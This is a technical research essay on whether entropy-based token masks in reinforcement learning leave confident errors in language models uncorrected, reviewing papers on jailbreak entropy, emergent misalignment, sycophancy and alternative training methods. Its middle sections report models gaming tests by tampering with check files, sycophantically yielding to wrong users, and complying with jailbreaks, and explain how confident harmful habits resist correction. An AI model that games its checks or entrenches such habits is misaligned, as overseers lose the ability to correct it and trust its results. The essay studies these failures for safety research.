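Uncertainty sampling and a high-entropy mask both leave a confident mistake uncorrected until something else makes the model uncertain, as happened when the classifier began to mistake people for cancers.

The main difference is that an active learner never receives the labels it doesn't request. When a mask limits a language model's updates to uncertain tokens, the checker has still scored the whole rollout, including the part where the agent skipped the backup, but the mask discards that score at the confident tokens. Active learning risks blind spots to reduce the number of labels needed, but the mask doesn't reduce the amount of checking, so removing it would require no new labels.

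A reward is much less informative than a label. A single label from group B would give the classifier the right answer for that case. A reward of 0 doesn't show that `upgrade` caused the database agent's failure or that `backup` would have been better, and in a zero-variance group it provides no signal. The classifier experiments therefore support the claim that selecting by uncertainty can preserve confident errors, but removing the mask would probably correct those errors less well than the experiments suggest.

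The rates don't apply to language models either. The Reuters classifiers began with ten labelled documents, so they could easily miss a whole kind of article. A language model has already been pretrained on a vast amount of text when reinforcement learning begins, and most of its confident tokens are probably fine. Training on its uncertain tokens can also correct confident choices indirectly, whereas labels from group C never help with group B.

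A common safeguard in active learning is to label some cases at random. The equivalent here would be to include a random 5% of the confident tokens that the mask would otherwise exclude. The database agent would then get, on average, a twentieth of the direct correction that unmasked training provides. Multiplying those updates by 20 would restore the average, but training would be less stable because each rare success that was included would cause a very large update.

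## Whether harmful behaviour is confident

A high-entropy mask can prevent the correction of harmful behaviour only if the model is confident at the tokens that produce it. Researchers have measured this most directly in models trained to refuse dangerous requests, which are usually less confident when they give harmful answers than when they refuse. There is less evidence about models that training has made harmful, and some of it suggests the opposite.

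### Refusals and harmful answers in safety-trained models

*Safety Instincts* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested four safety-trained models on 1,000 jailbreak attempts, prompts meant to get around a model's refusals, and averaged the token entropy over each response.

| Model | Mean entropy, refusals | Mean entropy, harmful responses | Cohen's $d$ | Chance that the harmful response is the more confident of a pair |
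|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 1.161 | 1.02 | 24% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.668 | 1.158 | 0.58 | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.911 | 1.413 | 0.94 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.651 | 1.016 | 0.83 | 28% |

The last column is calculated from Cohen's $d$, the gap between the two means divided by their pooled standard deviation $\sigma$. If both sets of entropies are normally distributed, the entropy of a random harmful response minus that of a random refusal has mean $d\sigma$ and standard deviation $\sqrt2\,\sigma$. The harmful response then has the lower entropy with probability $\Phi(-d/\sqrt2)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

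Entropy can't be negative, so the real distributions are not exactly normal. But Shen and colleagues also report the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, which requires no assumption about their shape. It is 0.569 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.303 for Llama-3.2-3B. With equal numbers of refusals and harmful responses, even the best entropy cutoff would misclassify 22% of responses from the first model and 35% from the second. Harmful responses tend to be less confident, but there are many exceptions.

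A response's average entropy is also a poor guide to the entropy of the token where the model began to comply. Suppose a harmful response of 100 tokens opens with "Sure", which the model gave 99% probability, and the other 99 tokens have an average entropy of 1.172. The response's average is 1.161, the same as the Llama-3.1-8B mean, but a mask would exclude the opening token.

Shen and colleagues also looked at individual tokens and found that words of refusal, such as "cannot" and "illegal", had the lowest entropy, while words of compliance, such as "Sure" and "Certainly", had the highest. This suggests that a mask would often keep the token where a model agrees to a harmful request. However, the list of compliance words also includes "make", "build" and "steps", which can appear anywhere in an answer, so the list doesn't isolate the decision to comply.

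All four models had already learned to refuse, and the harmful responses came from attacks that worked against that training. Shen and colleagues suggest that the conflict between the attack and the training raises entropy. The database agent has no such conflict, because no earlier training taught it to make a backup at that point.

### How much of the gap comes from stock phrases

Refusals are also repetitive. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), 87 of the 91 refusals that a Qwen2.5 model gave to one set of harmful prompts began with "I'm sorry, but I". *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared models trained only on reasons for refusing with models trained on a stock refusal statement followed by reasons. Training with the stock statement lowered entropy at the first token, for harmful requests and for harmless ones that looked harmful. Low entropy in a refusal may therefore partly reflect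 a memorised phrase rather than certainty that the request is harmful.

A fairer comparison sets harmful answers against harmless answers of a similar kind. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, provides one for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated topics. He measured three versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model on four harmless and five harmful datasets, with 400 examples from each. Averaging his figures across the datasets gives these entropies:

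| Version of the model | Harmless text | Harmful text |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.79 | 1.62 |
| Trained to follow instructions | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Then trained on insecure code | 1.24 | 1.27 |

Giordani found no significant difference between harmless and harmful text. In the misaligned version, datasets ranged from 0.79 to 1.60, so the kind of text mattered much more than whether it was harmful. The lowest figure was for the insecure code that version had trained on.

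The models did not write this text themselves, so the figures don't measure how confident the misaligned version is when it writes something harmful. Giordani gives one example that comes closer. After the words "I wish I could", the instruction-trained version strongly favoured "help", while the misaligned version spread its probability over many words, including "control" and "erase". A mask would probably keep an update at such an uncertain token, though a single prompt is weak evidence.

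### How harmful training changes confidence

In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tracked a model's confidence as it lost its safety training. They first identified 50 "safety tokens", including "cannot", "but" and "assistant", to which the safety-trained Qwen2.5-7B gave much higher probability in refusals than the base model did. Adding 5 to these tokens' logits in the base model cut the success rate of harmful prompts from 33.5% to 0.5%. Blocking the tokens instead raised it to 41.5%, while doing the same to random tokens made almost no difference.

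They then trained the safety-trained model on school mathematics mixed with harmful examples. The average probability of the safety tokens on harmful prompts fell steadily, and so did the share of safe responses.

This shows that confidence in refusing fell, which is not the same as confidence in giving harmful answers. Suppose a model can begin its answer by either refusing or agreeing.

| Stage of harmful training | Refuse | Agree | Token entropy |
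|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 99% | 1% | 0.056 |
| Halfway | 50% | 50% | 0.693 |
| After | 1% | 99% | 0.056 |

When the model is halfway through shifting from refusal to harmful output, a mask with an entropy threshold of 0.672 would allow an update that restores the refusal, but by the end of the shift it would block that update. Wang, Shi and colleagues didn't measure the entropy of the harmful output, so their results don't show how far the model shifted.

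A model can also become much more likely to produce harmful output without its average entropy falling. In Giordani's experiment, training on insecure code raised the average log probability of those code samples from −105 to −18, while the model's average entropy on them rose slightly, from 0.65 to 0.79.

### Rewarding confidence itself

Shen and colleagues used the entropy gap to train models to refuse more reliably. Their method samples four responses to each prompt and rewards each one with its average entropy, made negative:

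$$r_i=-\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}H_{i,t}$$

GRPO then turns these rewards into advantages, and a KL penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. Nobody labels any response as safe or harmful. The method works if the most confident response to a harmful request is usually a refusal.

Before training, the four models resisted 82.8% to 95.6% of jailbreak attempts on average across 20 kinds of attack. After 30 steps on about 15,000 prompts, they resisted 98.7% to 100%. Scores on mathematics and programming mostly held steady or rose. Rewarding high entropy instead lowered Llama-3.1-8B's resistance from 84.3% to 72.1%, while random rewards barely changed it (85.2%), so the gain depended on rewarding confidence. With longer training, the models sometimes refused harmless questions, because the reward favours confident refusals whether or not they are warranted.

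The same reward would probably make a model worse if its confident response was the harmful one. Suppose three of four responses are harmful, each with an average entropy of 0.477, and the fourth is a refusal with an average of 1.161. Each harmful response gets an advantage of +0.58 and the refusal gets −1.73, so training makes refusals rarer. If all four responses were harmful, a checker that gave each of them 0 would produce no update, but the entropy reward would still produce one, because entropies almost always differ slightly and GRPO scales up small differences. That update would favour the harmful response with the most confident wording.

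Shen and colleagues did not test this case, since all their models started out refusing most attacks. But *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) reports that training on a token-entropy reward, which rewards confidence, eventually collapsed even with a KL penalty.

Low entropy can also protect a behaviour from later training. *Token Buncher* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to defend released models against people who might retrain them to be harmful. It trains the model to answer harmful requests with very low entropy, so that later reinforcement learning has few alternatives to reward. The paper proves that the size of the gradient is at most a constant times the square root of the model's average entropy. Since this bound doesn't depend on what the model is confident about, a confident harmful habit would resist corrective training in the same way.

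In tests, the full defence reduced harmfulness scores after an attack by 52.4% on average. Besides lowering entropy, it adds noise meant to degrade the model's output if someone trains it towards harm, so low entropy may not account for the whole effect. Directly minimising entropy, without the rest of the method, helped much less because the low entropy did not carry over to all new harmful requests.

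### A rate is not an entropy

Developers and testers often report how frequently a model misbehaves, but this doesn't show how uncertain the model was. Suppose an agent cheats in half of its runs across a set of test scenarios. It could be equally likely to cheat or not in every scenario, or it could always cheat in half of them and never in the others. If the choice depended on one token with two options, the entropy at that token would be 0.693 nats in the first case and zero in the second.

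Comparing temperatures can help separate these cases, because at temperature 0 a model always writes its most probable token. *Countdown-Code* (2026) studied models that could pass an arithmetic test by tampering with its files. A 3-billion-parameter model that learned to do this through reinforcement learning alone cheated 60.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 60.0% at temperature 1. If a single token decided whether it cheated, with a 60% chance of cheating on every puzzle, it would have cheated on all of them at temperature 0. The nearly equal rates suggest that whether it cheats depends mostly on the puzzle and not on random sampling, although a mixture of more and less certain decisions could give the same result.

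In *Countdown-Code*, a 7-billion-parameter model that had supervised training before reinforcement learning cheated 96.3% of the time at temperature 0, nearly always by disabling the check. The paper describes this as a collapse onto a single strategy. Of these results, this one comes closest to showing confident harm, but the paper does not report the entropy of the tokens involved. The cheating rate can't substitute for it, because at temperature 0 a command with 51% probability appears every time, just as one with 99.9% does.

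Repeated sampling shows that models usually comply with harmful requests less consistently than they refuse them. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, sampling each prompt 20 times across four temperatures. Between 18% and 28% of the prompts got different kinds of response, such as both refusal and compliance. Larsen describes a large group of prompts that the models consistently refused and a smaller group on which they wavered, but no comparable group with which they consistently complied. Responses to copyright requests were the least stable, and the models complied with 45.9% of those requests.

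Within each model, prompts that got more compliance also had less consistent responses, with correlations of −0.47 to −0.70. This is partly true by definition, because occasional compliance makes responses less consistent when a model usually refuses. The inconsistency still helps training, because the rollouts then earn different rewards.

### Yielding to users after a confident answer

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, also occurs when a model is initially confident in its answer. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, tested seven models on multiple-choice questions in medicine, economics and business. They sampled 50 or 100 answers to each question, then challenged the model's choice by suggesting a different, wrong option.

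The models switched to the user's suggestion in 10% to 29% of cases, depending on the subject, when every sample had given the same answer, and in 30% to 40% when the samples disagreed. They were therefore more likely to switch when uncertain, but confident answers were so common that many switches still followed them. Based on the published rates, about 70% of GPT-5.4's switches on economics questions followed a unanimous first answer, compared with about 40% on business questions.

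These figures measure certainty about the first answer, before the user objected. The harmful decision is the later switch, and Guo and colleagues did not measure its entropy. A model with high certainty about its first answer could have low or equally high certainty about the switch.

In *BrokenMath* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev asked models to prove 501 false statements adapted from competition problems. Qwen3-4B attempted a proof 55.5% of the time, and these sycophantic responses had slightly higher entropy on average than its other responses. The difference was too small to identify sycophantic proofs reliably. Stated confidence was not a consistent sign of sycophancy either. It was higher in sycophantic responses for two Qwen models, lower for o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, and no different for gpt-oss-120b.

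### Masked harm and unrewarded harm

Confident harmful behaviour can escape correction in two ways. In masked harm, the behaviour lowers the reward, but the mask blocks the resulting update. In unrewarded harm, the behaviour doesn't lower the reward, so there is no corrective update for the mask to block. The database agent can show either kind, depending on what its checker tests.

| Agent's choice to skip the backup | Checker looks for a backup | Checker tests only whether the upgrade worked |
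|---|---|---|
| Uncertain, 55% | Training can correct it under the mask | Training has no reason to correct it |
| Confident, 99% | The mask blocks direct correction | Training has no reason to correct it, with or without the mask |

Removing the mask can help only in the lower left case. The other failures need a better checker. To find out which kind of failure it is, a developer could force the agent to write `backup` in some rollouts and `upgrade` in others, then compare their average rewards. If the rollouts with a backup don't score higher, the problem is in the reward.

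A faulty reward can also make harm more common. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) trained a model with a checker that accepted some cheating responses as well as correct ones. When the share of cheating responses started at 50%, the checker accepted more responses as training went on, but fewer were correct. When the share started at 10%, both acceptance and correctness rose.

In such cases, a mask could limit the damage. Suppose the checker also rewards speed, so that skipping the backup earns more. If an agent skips it 55% of the time, training would raise that probability to about 60%. The entropy would then fall below 0.672, and the mask would block further direct updates. Without the mask, training could keep raising the probability towards 100%. The mask would also stop direct training from raising the probability of a good choice above about 60%.

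Most of the harmful behaviours measured in these studies seem to arise because the reward doesn't penalise them. The *Countdown-Code* models cheated because cheating earned the reward. Petrov and colleagues cite earlier findings that human raters, and the reward models trained on their judgements, favour persuasive but untruthful answers, which would encourage sycophancy. A checker for mathematics problems never tests whether a model refuses a dangerous request. Updating the model's confident decisions as well would not correct any of these problems.

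### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained a model with a high-entropy mask and measured its harmful behaviour. The mask's main tests, by Wang and colleagues, covered mathematics and programming. *SafeSteer* (2026) is similar in that it restricts safety training to selected tokens and measures how often attacks succeed, but it selects tokens that a safety-trained teacher favours in refusals, whatever their entropy.

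A direct test could use supervised training to give copies of one agent a harmful habit at different strengths, such as skipping backups 60%, 90%, 99% and 99.9% of the time. Each copy would then go through three separate reinforcement learning runs with a checker that penalises the habit. One run would update all tokens, one the 20% with the highest entropy, and one a random 20%. The random run would show whether any harmful behaviour left after the high-entropy run came from choosing tokens by entropy or just from updating fewer of them.

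The researchers would record the entropy at the decisive token throughout training and count skipped backups on both familiar and new tasks. They should also include a second habit that the checker ignores, such as deleting the upgrade's log. If this habit weakened too, that would have to be a side effect of other updates, since the reward never penalised it.

The mask should matter most for habits of intermediate strength. If the model skips the backup 60% of the time, the decision is uncertain enough to pass the mask at first. If it skips the backup 99.9% of the time, groups of 16 rollouts would almost never include one, so even training on all tokens would rarely have a backup to learn from. To separate the mask's effect from this shortage, the researchers could force one rollout in each group to make the backup. They would need to adjust the size of the resulting update, because the model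 would almost never have written that command itself.

A second test could use harmful behaviour that arises without deliberate training. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) provides text games with built-in opportunities to cheat, and a program can detect whether a model took one. Researchers could first leave cheating unpenalised during training, wait until it becomes common, then penalise it and compare how quickly it declines with and without the mask.

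## Methods that push harder on confident errors

If ordinary training corrects confident errors too slowly, developers can enlarge the updates that target them, or at least keep the updates that a high-entropy mask would drop. Researchers tried five such methods in 2025 and 2026. All five raised average scores, but some would hardly help the database agent, and none of the trials clearly shows that the gains came from correcting confident errors.

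### Penalising errors that training has made likelier

GRPO gives every wrong rollout in a group the same advantage. Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction*, propose a larger penalty for wrong rollouts that have become more probable during training. Their method, ACE, compares the probability of a wrong rollout $y$ under the current weights, $\pi_\theta$, with its probability under the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

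$$c=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

It then multiplies the rollout's negative advantage by a factor that grows with this confidence shift:

$$A_{\text{ACE}}=A\,\big[1+\alpha\log(1+e^{c})\big]$$

Right rollouts keep their usual advantage. With the default strength, $\alpha=1$, the formula gives these penalties:

| Confidence shift $c$ | Change in the rollout's probability | Penalty multiplied by | Xu and colleagues' name for it |
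|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4 times as likely | 3.13 | Overconfident error |
| 0 | No change | 1.69 | Exploratory error |
| −3 | A twentieth as likely | 1.05 | Self-correcting error |

The researchers trained three models on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested them on MATH-500, measuring how often a single attempt succeeded and how often at least one of 32 attempts did.

| Model | One try, GRPO | One try, ACE | 32 tries, starting model | 32 tries, GRPO | 32 tries, ACE |
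|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 73.4 | 74.2 | 93.5 | 91.3 | 94.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 69.4 | 70.1 | 90.6 | 88.6 | 91.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.9 | 54.1 | 84.8 | 79.3 | 81.5 |

Success within 32 tries is a better guide to persistent errors than average accuracy, because a model that fails 32 times in a row is nearly always wrong on that problem. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO left about 44 of the 500 problems unsolved after 32 tries and ACE left about 29. The starting model left about 33, so most of ACE's benefit came from preventing a loss that GRPO would have caused. For Llama, ACE prevented less than half of the loss from GRPO. DAPO alone did about as well as ACE on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, solving 94.6% of problems within 32 tries, and adding ACE to DAPO raised this to 96.1%.

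Xu and colleagues also sampled answers to held-out problems every 25 training steps. At every checkpoint, a smaller share of wrong rollouts had a positive confidence shift under ACE than under GRPO, and the positive shifts were smaller on average. ACE directly penalises these shifts, so the result confirms that the penalty works as designed, but it is weaker evidence that the models stopped making particular mistakes.

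### Where ACE falls short

The multipliers in the first table are based on the shift of a whole rollout, but in practice ACE divides the shift by the number of tokens. If training has made a wrong rollout of 1,000 tokens 7.4 times as likely, the shift becomes 0.002 and the multiplier is 1.69, not 3.13. Even an average shift of 0.1 per token gives only 1.74. ACE therefore comes close to raising every penalty by 70%, regardless of how much training has changed the rollout's probability.

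A run with a constant 70% increase would show how much the confidence shift matters, but the paper has no such run. It does test a version that removes the constant increase by replacing $\log(1+e^c)$ with the shift $c$ when $c$ is positive and with zero otherwise. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this version solved 93.1% of problems within 32 tries, achieving 60% of ACE's gain over GRPO. So the shift may matter, although such a large gain is surprising if most multipliers were close to 1.

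ACE also can't detect errors that the starting model already made with confidence. If the database agent gave `upgrade` a 99% probability before training, raising it to 100% would add at most $\ln(1/0.99)=0.01$ to the shift, whereas raising a wrong token's probability from 1% to 99% adds 4.6. ACE would therefore treat the agent's original error as ordinary exploration. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on a well-calibrated starting model.

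Larger penalties also do least for the most confident errors. In a two-way choice where the wrong option has probability $p$, penalties supply only $1-p$ of the average correction, so multiplying them by $m$ multiplies the whole correction by

$$p+(1-p)\,m$$

With ACE's multiplier of 3.13 for an overconfident error, the gain shrinks quickly as confidence rises:

| Probability of the wrong option | Direct correction multiplied by |
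|---|---|
| 60% | 1.85 |
| 90% | 1.21 |
| 99% | 1.02 |
| 99.9% | 1.002 |

Tripling the penalty on `upgrade` would speed up the database agent's correction by about 2%. To help more, a method has to enlarge the update from the rare rollout that writes `backup`.

### Scaling up confident steps

In *Harnessing Uncertainty*, the ByteDance paper that treats small updates at confident steps as a defect, Wang and colleagues enlarge those updates in successes and failures alike. Their method, entropy-modulated policy gradients (EMPG), averages the token entropy over each agent step and rescales these averages within the batch, so that the most confident step has $h=0$ and the least confident has $h=1$. It then multiplies the step's advantage by

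$$g(h_t)=\frac{e^{-k h_t}}{\operatorname{mean}(e^{-k h})}$$

with $k=1$ in the experiments. The average weight is one, so larger updates at confident steps come at the expense of uncertain ones. If the entropies are evenly spread, the most confident step gets a weight of 1.58 and the least confident gets 0.58.

These weights would only partly offset the effect they are meant to counter. With groups of 16 rollouts, a 50/50 choice gets a push about 13 times as large as an error made with 99% probability, and the weights would reduce that ratio to about 5. A confident command may also not receive the larger weight if the agent's reasoning before it is uncertain, because the step's average entropy includes the reasoning.

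EMPG adds a second term, a bonus for actions that lead to a confident next step:

$$A_{\text{mod}}=A\,g(h_t)+\zeta\,e^{-k' h_{t+1}}$$

Here $k'$ is also 1, and $\zeta$ is 0.05 or 0.1. The researchers tested the method on ALFWorld, the simulated household; WebShop, an online shopping task; and Deep Search, a question-answering task that requires several web searches.

| Task | Model size | Base algorithm | Without EMPG | With EMPG |
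|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 1.5B | GRPO | 65.6 | 73.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1.5B | DAPO | 80.8 | 88.1 |
| ALFWorld | 7B | GRPO | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| ALFWorld | 7B | DAPO | 90.0 | 91.6 |
| WebShop | 1.5B | GRPO | 58.2 | 60.8 |
| WebShop | 1.5B | DAPO | 73.2 | 73.8 |
| WebShop | 7B | GRPO | 65.6 | 69.3 |
| WebShop | 7B | DAPO | 79.6 | 82.7 |
| Deep Search | 32B | DAPO | 62.0 | 65.3 |

EMPG helped in every comparison, and because these are agent tasks, the results are more relevant to the database agent than mathematics scores are. But they don't show that EMPG helped by correcting confident errors. The Deep Search ablation tests the scaling and the bonus separately, but it doesn't separate the effect of confident errors from that of confident successes. The scaling alone raised the average on unfamiliar datasets from 59.8 to 63.7 but barely changed it on familiar ones, from 63.5 to 63.7. The bonus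 alone raised the unfamiliar average to 61.4 and the familiar one to 66.1. *Harnessing Uncertainty* attributes the scaling's benefit on unfamiliar data to smaller updates at uncertain steps, which is unrelated to correcting confident errors. A run that scaled up updates at confident steps only in failed rollouts would directly test whether correcting these errors helps.

The bonus could strengthen a confident error, because it doesn't depend on whether the rollout succeeded. Suppose all 16 database rollouts skip the backup and continue with complete confidence. Their ordinary advantages are zero, but the bonus remains. With $\zeta=0.05$ and evenly spread entropies, each `upgrade` step has an advantage of about +0.02 after EMPG subtracts the batch average. DAPO would discard this group, but GRPO would keep it and slightly reinforce the mistake.

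### Keeping a smaller update at confident tokens

Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Gated Selective Policy Optimization*, take a position between a mask and ordinary training. The most uncertain 10% of tokens in each response get the full update. Every other token keeps the sign of its update, but the method multiplies the size by

$$\phi(p)=p(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the probability of the token that the model wrote. A token at 90% keeps 9% of its update, and one at 99% keeps about 1%. Because the formula gives the same value for 1% as for 99%, the rare `backup` also keeps only 1%. Direct correction of the database agent's error would take about a hundred times as long as with ordinary training.

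The main ablation used AIME 2024 problems and five training runs per version.

| Treatment of tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full update for the most uncertain 10%, smaller signed update for the rest | 22.0 |
| Full update for all tokens | 18.9 |
| Full update for a random 10%, smaller signed update for the rest | 19.1 |
| As in the first row, but confident tokens always become more likely | 17.2 |

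Hu and colleagues conclude from the last row that the sign of the update is essential. That row shows that reinforcing confident tokens in wrong answers is harmful, but the ablation doesn't test a mask, which would give those tokens zero update. The first two rows support selective training, because shrinking the updates at confident tokens raised accuracy by about three points.

In *HTPO*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) sort tokens into eight groups by problem difficulty, whether the answer was right, and whether the token was among the most uncertain 20%. In wrong answers, confident tokens keep their ordinary penalty, but uncertain tokens get a heavier one because *HTPO* keeps penalising them after DAPO's clipping would have stopped the update. The reasoning is that most confident tokens in a wrong answer are neutral or correct, while uncertain ones more often start the mistake.

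An 8-billion-parameter base model trained this way averaged 46.6 on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 41.5 for DAPO and 42.0 for a high-entropy mask. When Yao and colleagues applied the special rules one group at a time, the heavier penalty for uncertain tokens in wrong answers to hard problems helped most, raising the average on the two AIME tests from 28.6 to 32.6. They also argue that training must suppress confident tokens in wrong answers to easy problems, where the model may have what they call "inherent erroneous biases". But no run removed the ordinary penalty from those tokens, so the results don't show whether that penalty mattered.

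Another HTPO test is closer to the database agent's rare success. In right answers to hard problems, HTPO discards updates for the 0.6% of tokens with the lowest entropy. Discarding 30% instead lowered the AIME average from 30.6 to 27.9, slightly below the 28.6 of ordinary training. This suggests that confident tokens in rare successes carry some useful signal, though scores for other cut-offs varied irregularly. Both cut-offs would probably keep the update for `backup`, which has an entropy of 0.056, because about half of all tokens in a similar model had entropy below 0.01.

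### Comparing confident passages across rollouts

A more selective approach is to check which confident passages occur only in failures. *Beyond High-Entropy Exploration* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called LESS. It leaves the most uncertain tokens alone and looks for unbroken runs of at least five confident tokens. It then changes each run's advantage according to where else in the group that run appears.

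| Rollouts containing the passage | Advantage multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Right and wrong ones | 0 |
| Only right ones | The share of right rollouts that contain it |
| Only wrong ones | The share of wrong rollouts that contain it |

For shorter runs, LESS divides the advantage by the number of right or wrong rollouts in the group. The paper describes the method as amplifying useful passages and suppressing harmful ones, but no multiplier exceeds 1, so it works by weakening the other updates.

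These rules suit the database agent well. If only one of 16 rollouts makes the backup, its backup command appears in every successful rollout and so keeps its full advantage of +3.87. If the 15 failures all use the same upgrade command, that command keeps its full penalty. Routine text that appears in both successful and failed rollouts gets no update. But LESS depends on exact repetition. If each failure words the mistake differently, each version gets only a fifteenth of the penalty. And if the agent sometimes succeeds despite a bad habit, the habit appears in both kinds of rollout and gets no penalty.

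Chen and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models and averaged their scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO | High-entropy mask | LESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math, 1.5B | 37.8 | 38.6 | 41.1 |
| Math, 7B | 45.9 | 46.0 | 47.7 |
| General, 7B | 40.9 | 41.8 | 42.9 |

The mask was again no worse than ordinary training on average. LESS beat it by 1 to 2.5 points, which suggests the confident tokens hold a signal that neither the mask nor GRPO uses well. In the version published in 2026, Chen and colleagues also report gains with GSPO, an algorithm that clips updates for whole responses instead of single tokens.

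LESS also raised the score for the worst of 32 attempts, from 13.4 to 21.2 for the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. This is good evidence that it reduces occasional failures, but not that it reduces confident errors. The score on a problem can improve only if all 32 attempts are right, whereas a confident error makes nearly all of them wrong.

Entropy measurements showed that wrong responses often became about as confident as right ones under GRPO, while LESS kept them relatively uncertain. This fits the claim that ordinary training can entrench mistakes, although wrong responses would also look relatively uncertain if LESS simply made right ones more confident. The only ablation varied the minimum passage length, so it doesn't separate the effect of penalizing passages unique to failures from the effects of the other two rules.

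### The database agent under each method

The table compares each method's total push on the logit of `backup` in a group where one of 16 rollouts makes the backup. The totals leave out clipping and effects from other tokens.

| Method | Total push towards `backup` | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| High-entropy mask | 0 | |
| Entropy-Gated Selective Policy Optimization | 0.04 | |
| GRPO | 3.87 | |
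| HTPO | 3.87 | `backup` is not among the least uncertain 0.6% |
| LESS | 3.87 | All failures use the same command |
| ACE | 3.90 | The error is as likely as in the starting model |
| EMPG, scaling only | 6.1 | The step is the most confident in the batch |

Most of the benefit comes from not masking the token. EMPG increases the correction by a little over half, while ACE increases it by less than 1%.

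None of these multipliers has any effect in a zero-variance group, because every advantage is already zero. The database prompt produces such a group on about 85% of visits.

### Side effects of larger penalties

Yu and colleagues found that about half of the steps in the wrong solutions they examined were correct, so a larger penalty on a whole rollout also discourages correct steps more strongly.

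Under GRPO, much of this harm cancels out, because successes and failures push shared text in opposite directions. ACE breaks this balance. If eight rollouts succeed and eight fail, a multiplier of 1.69 on the failures makes the advantages add up to $8-8\times1.69=-5.5$ instead of zero, so training lowers the probability of shared tokens that have nothing to do with the failure. A penalty has little effect on a confident token at first, but its push on the token's logit is ten times as large at 90% probability as at 99%, so the damage could speed up. The push from a reward shrinks as the token becomes more likely.

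There is some evidence that excessive penalties do harm. When Xu and colleagues raised ACE's strength from 1 to 5, single-try accuracy fell from 74.2% to 72.4%, below GRPO's 73.4%. They also prove that ACE always makes gradients larger on average, and that it makes them noisier under typical conditions. They argue that the useful part of the gradient grows faster than the noise when $\alpha$ is small, but complete the argument only for a simple Gaussian model.

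Training can remain stable with larger updates at confident steps. On Deep Search, DAPO's divergence from its reference model became erratic after about 240 steps, while the run with EMPG stayed steady. EMPG also shrinks the updates at uncertain steps, which may explain the stability. Its gains were uneven. With GRPO and the 7-billion-parameter model, overall success in the simulated household rose by 3.7 points, but success on cleaning tasks fell from 88.1% to 74.8%.

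Research on shortening answers offers a parallel. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* argues that a length penalty on a whole response discourages necessary steps as well as unnecessary ones. Its method reduces the advantage only at uncertain tokens late in overlong correct answers. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised average accuracy from 64.9% to 68.7% and halved the length of answers. Efficient Reason, which penalises the whole response, produced answers of similar length but lowered accuracy to 62.9%. Laser, another length-based method, reached 68.2% with somewhat longer answers, so a penalty on whole responses doesn't have to reduce accuracy.

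The five methods could plausibly make a model less fluent, but none of their trials reports a measure of fluency. The benchmarks check final answers or completed tasks, so a model could write noticeably worse prose without losing points.

### What the alternatives cost

Changing the advantage is attractive mainly because it adds very little computation. Xu and colleagues report that ACE's overhead is less than 0.1% of training time, since GRPO already computes the reference model's probabilities for its KL penalty. DAPO has no such penalty, so adding ACE to it requires an extra pass through the reference model. Hu and colleagues measured an overhead of 3.4% for their method. The alternatives need more computation, but they can work even when every rollout fails.

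| Approach | Main cost | What developers need | When all 16 rollouts skip the backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger updates | Close to zero | A checker | No correction |
| Teacher | Running a second model on every response | A teacher that makes backups | Can correct |
| Step-level grading | Building and running a grader | A reliable standard for each step | Can penalise `upgrade`, but doesn't supply `backup` |
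| Forced exploration | Extra continuations | A way to choose where to branch | Can correct if it tries `backup` |
| Supervised correction | Writing or collecting examples | Knowledge of the right action | Can correct |

Imitating a stronger teacher model is the simplest option if a suitable one exists. Step-level grading doesn't need a teacher, but *Harnessing Uncertainty* points out that graders require expensive human labels, synthetic labels are noisy, and graders often work poorly on unfamiliar problems.

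How much generation forced exploration needs depends on how well developers can guess where the error is. In a 3,000-token response, the least uncertain 80% is 2,400 tokens. Trying one alternative at each of these tokens, and continuing each to the response's original length, would take as much generation as 1,200 full responses, or 75 times a normal group of 16. Trying an alternative at only one in 20 of them would take the equivalent of 60 full responses, but would probably miss the decisive token. If developers already suspect that the agent skips backups, they can force the backup command and need only a few extra rollouts.

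Supervised correction requires the same knowledge, and it can take a lot of work when the right behaviour is hard to write down. Hu and colleagues used 12,500 worked solutions before their reinforcement learning began. Making a backup is much easier to demonstrate. The examples don't have to remove the habit of skipping backups completely. If they raise the agent's chance of making a backup from 1% to 20%, a group of 16 rollouts will include at least one backup 97% of the time, and ordinary reinforcement learning can then raise that chance further.
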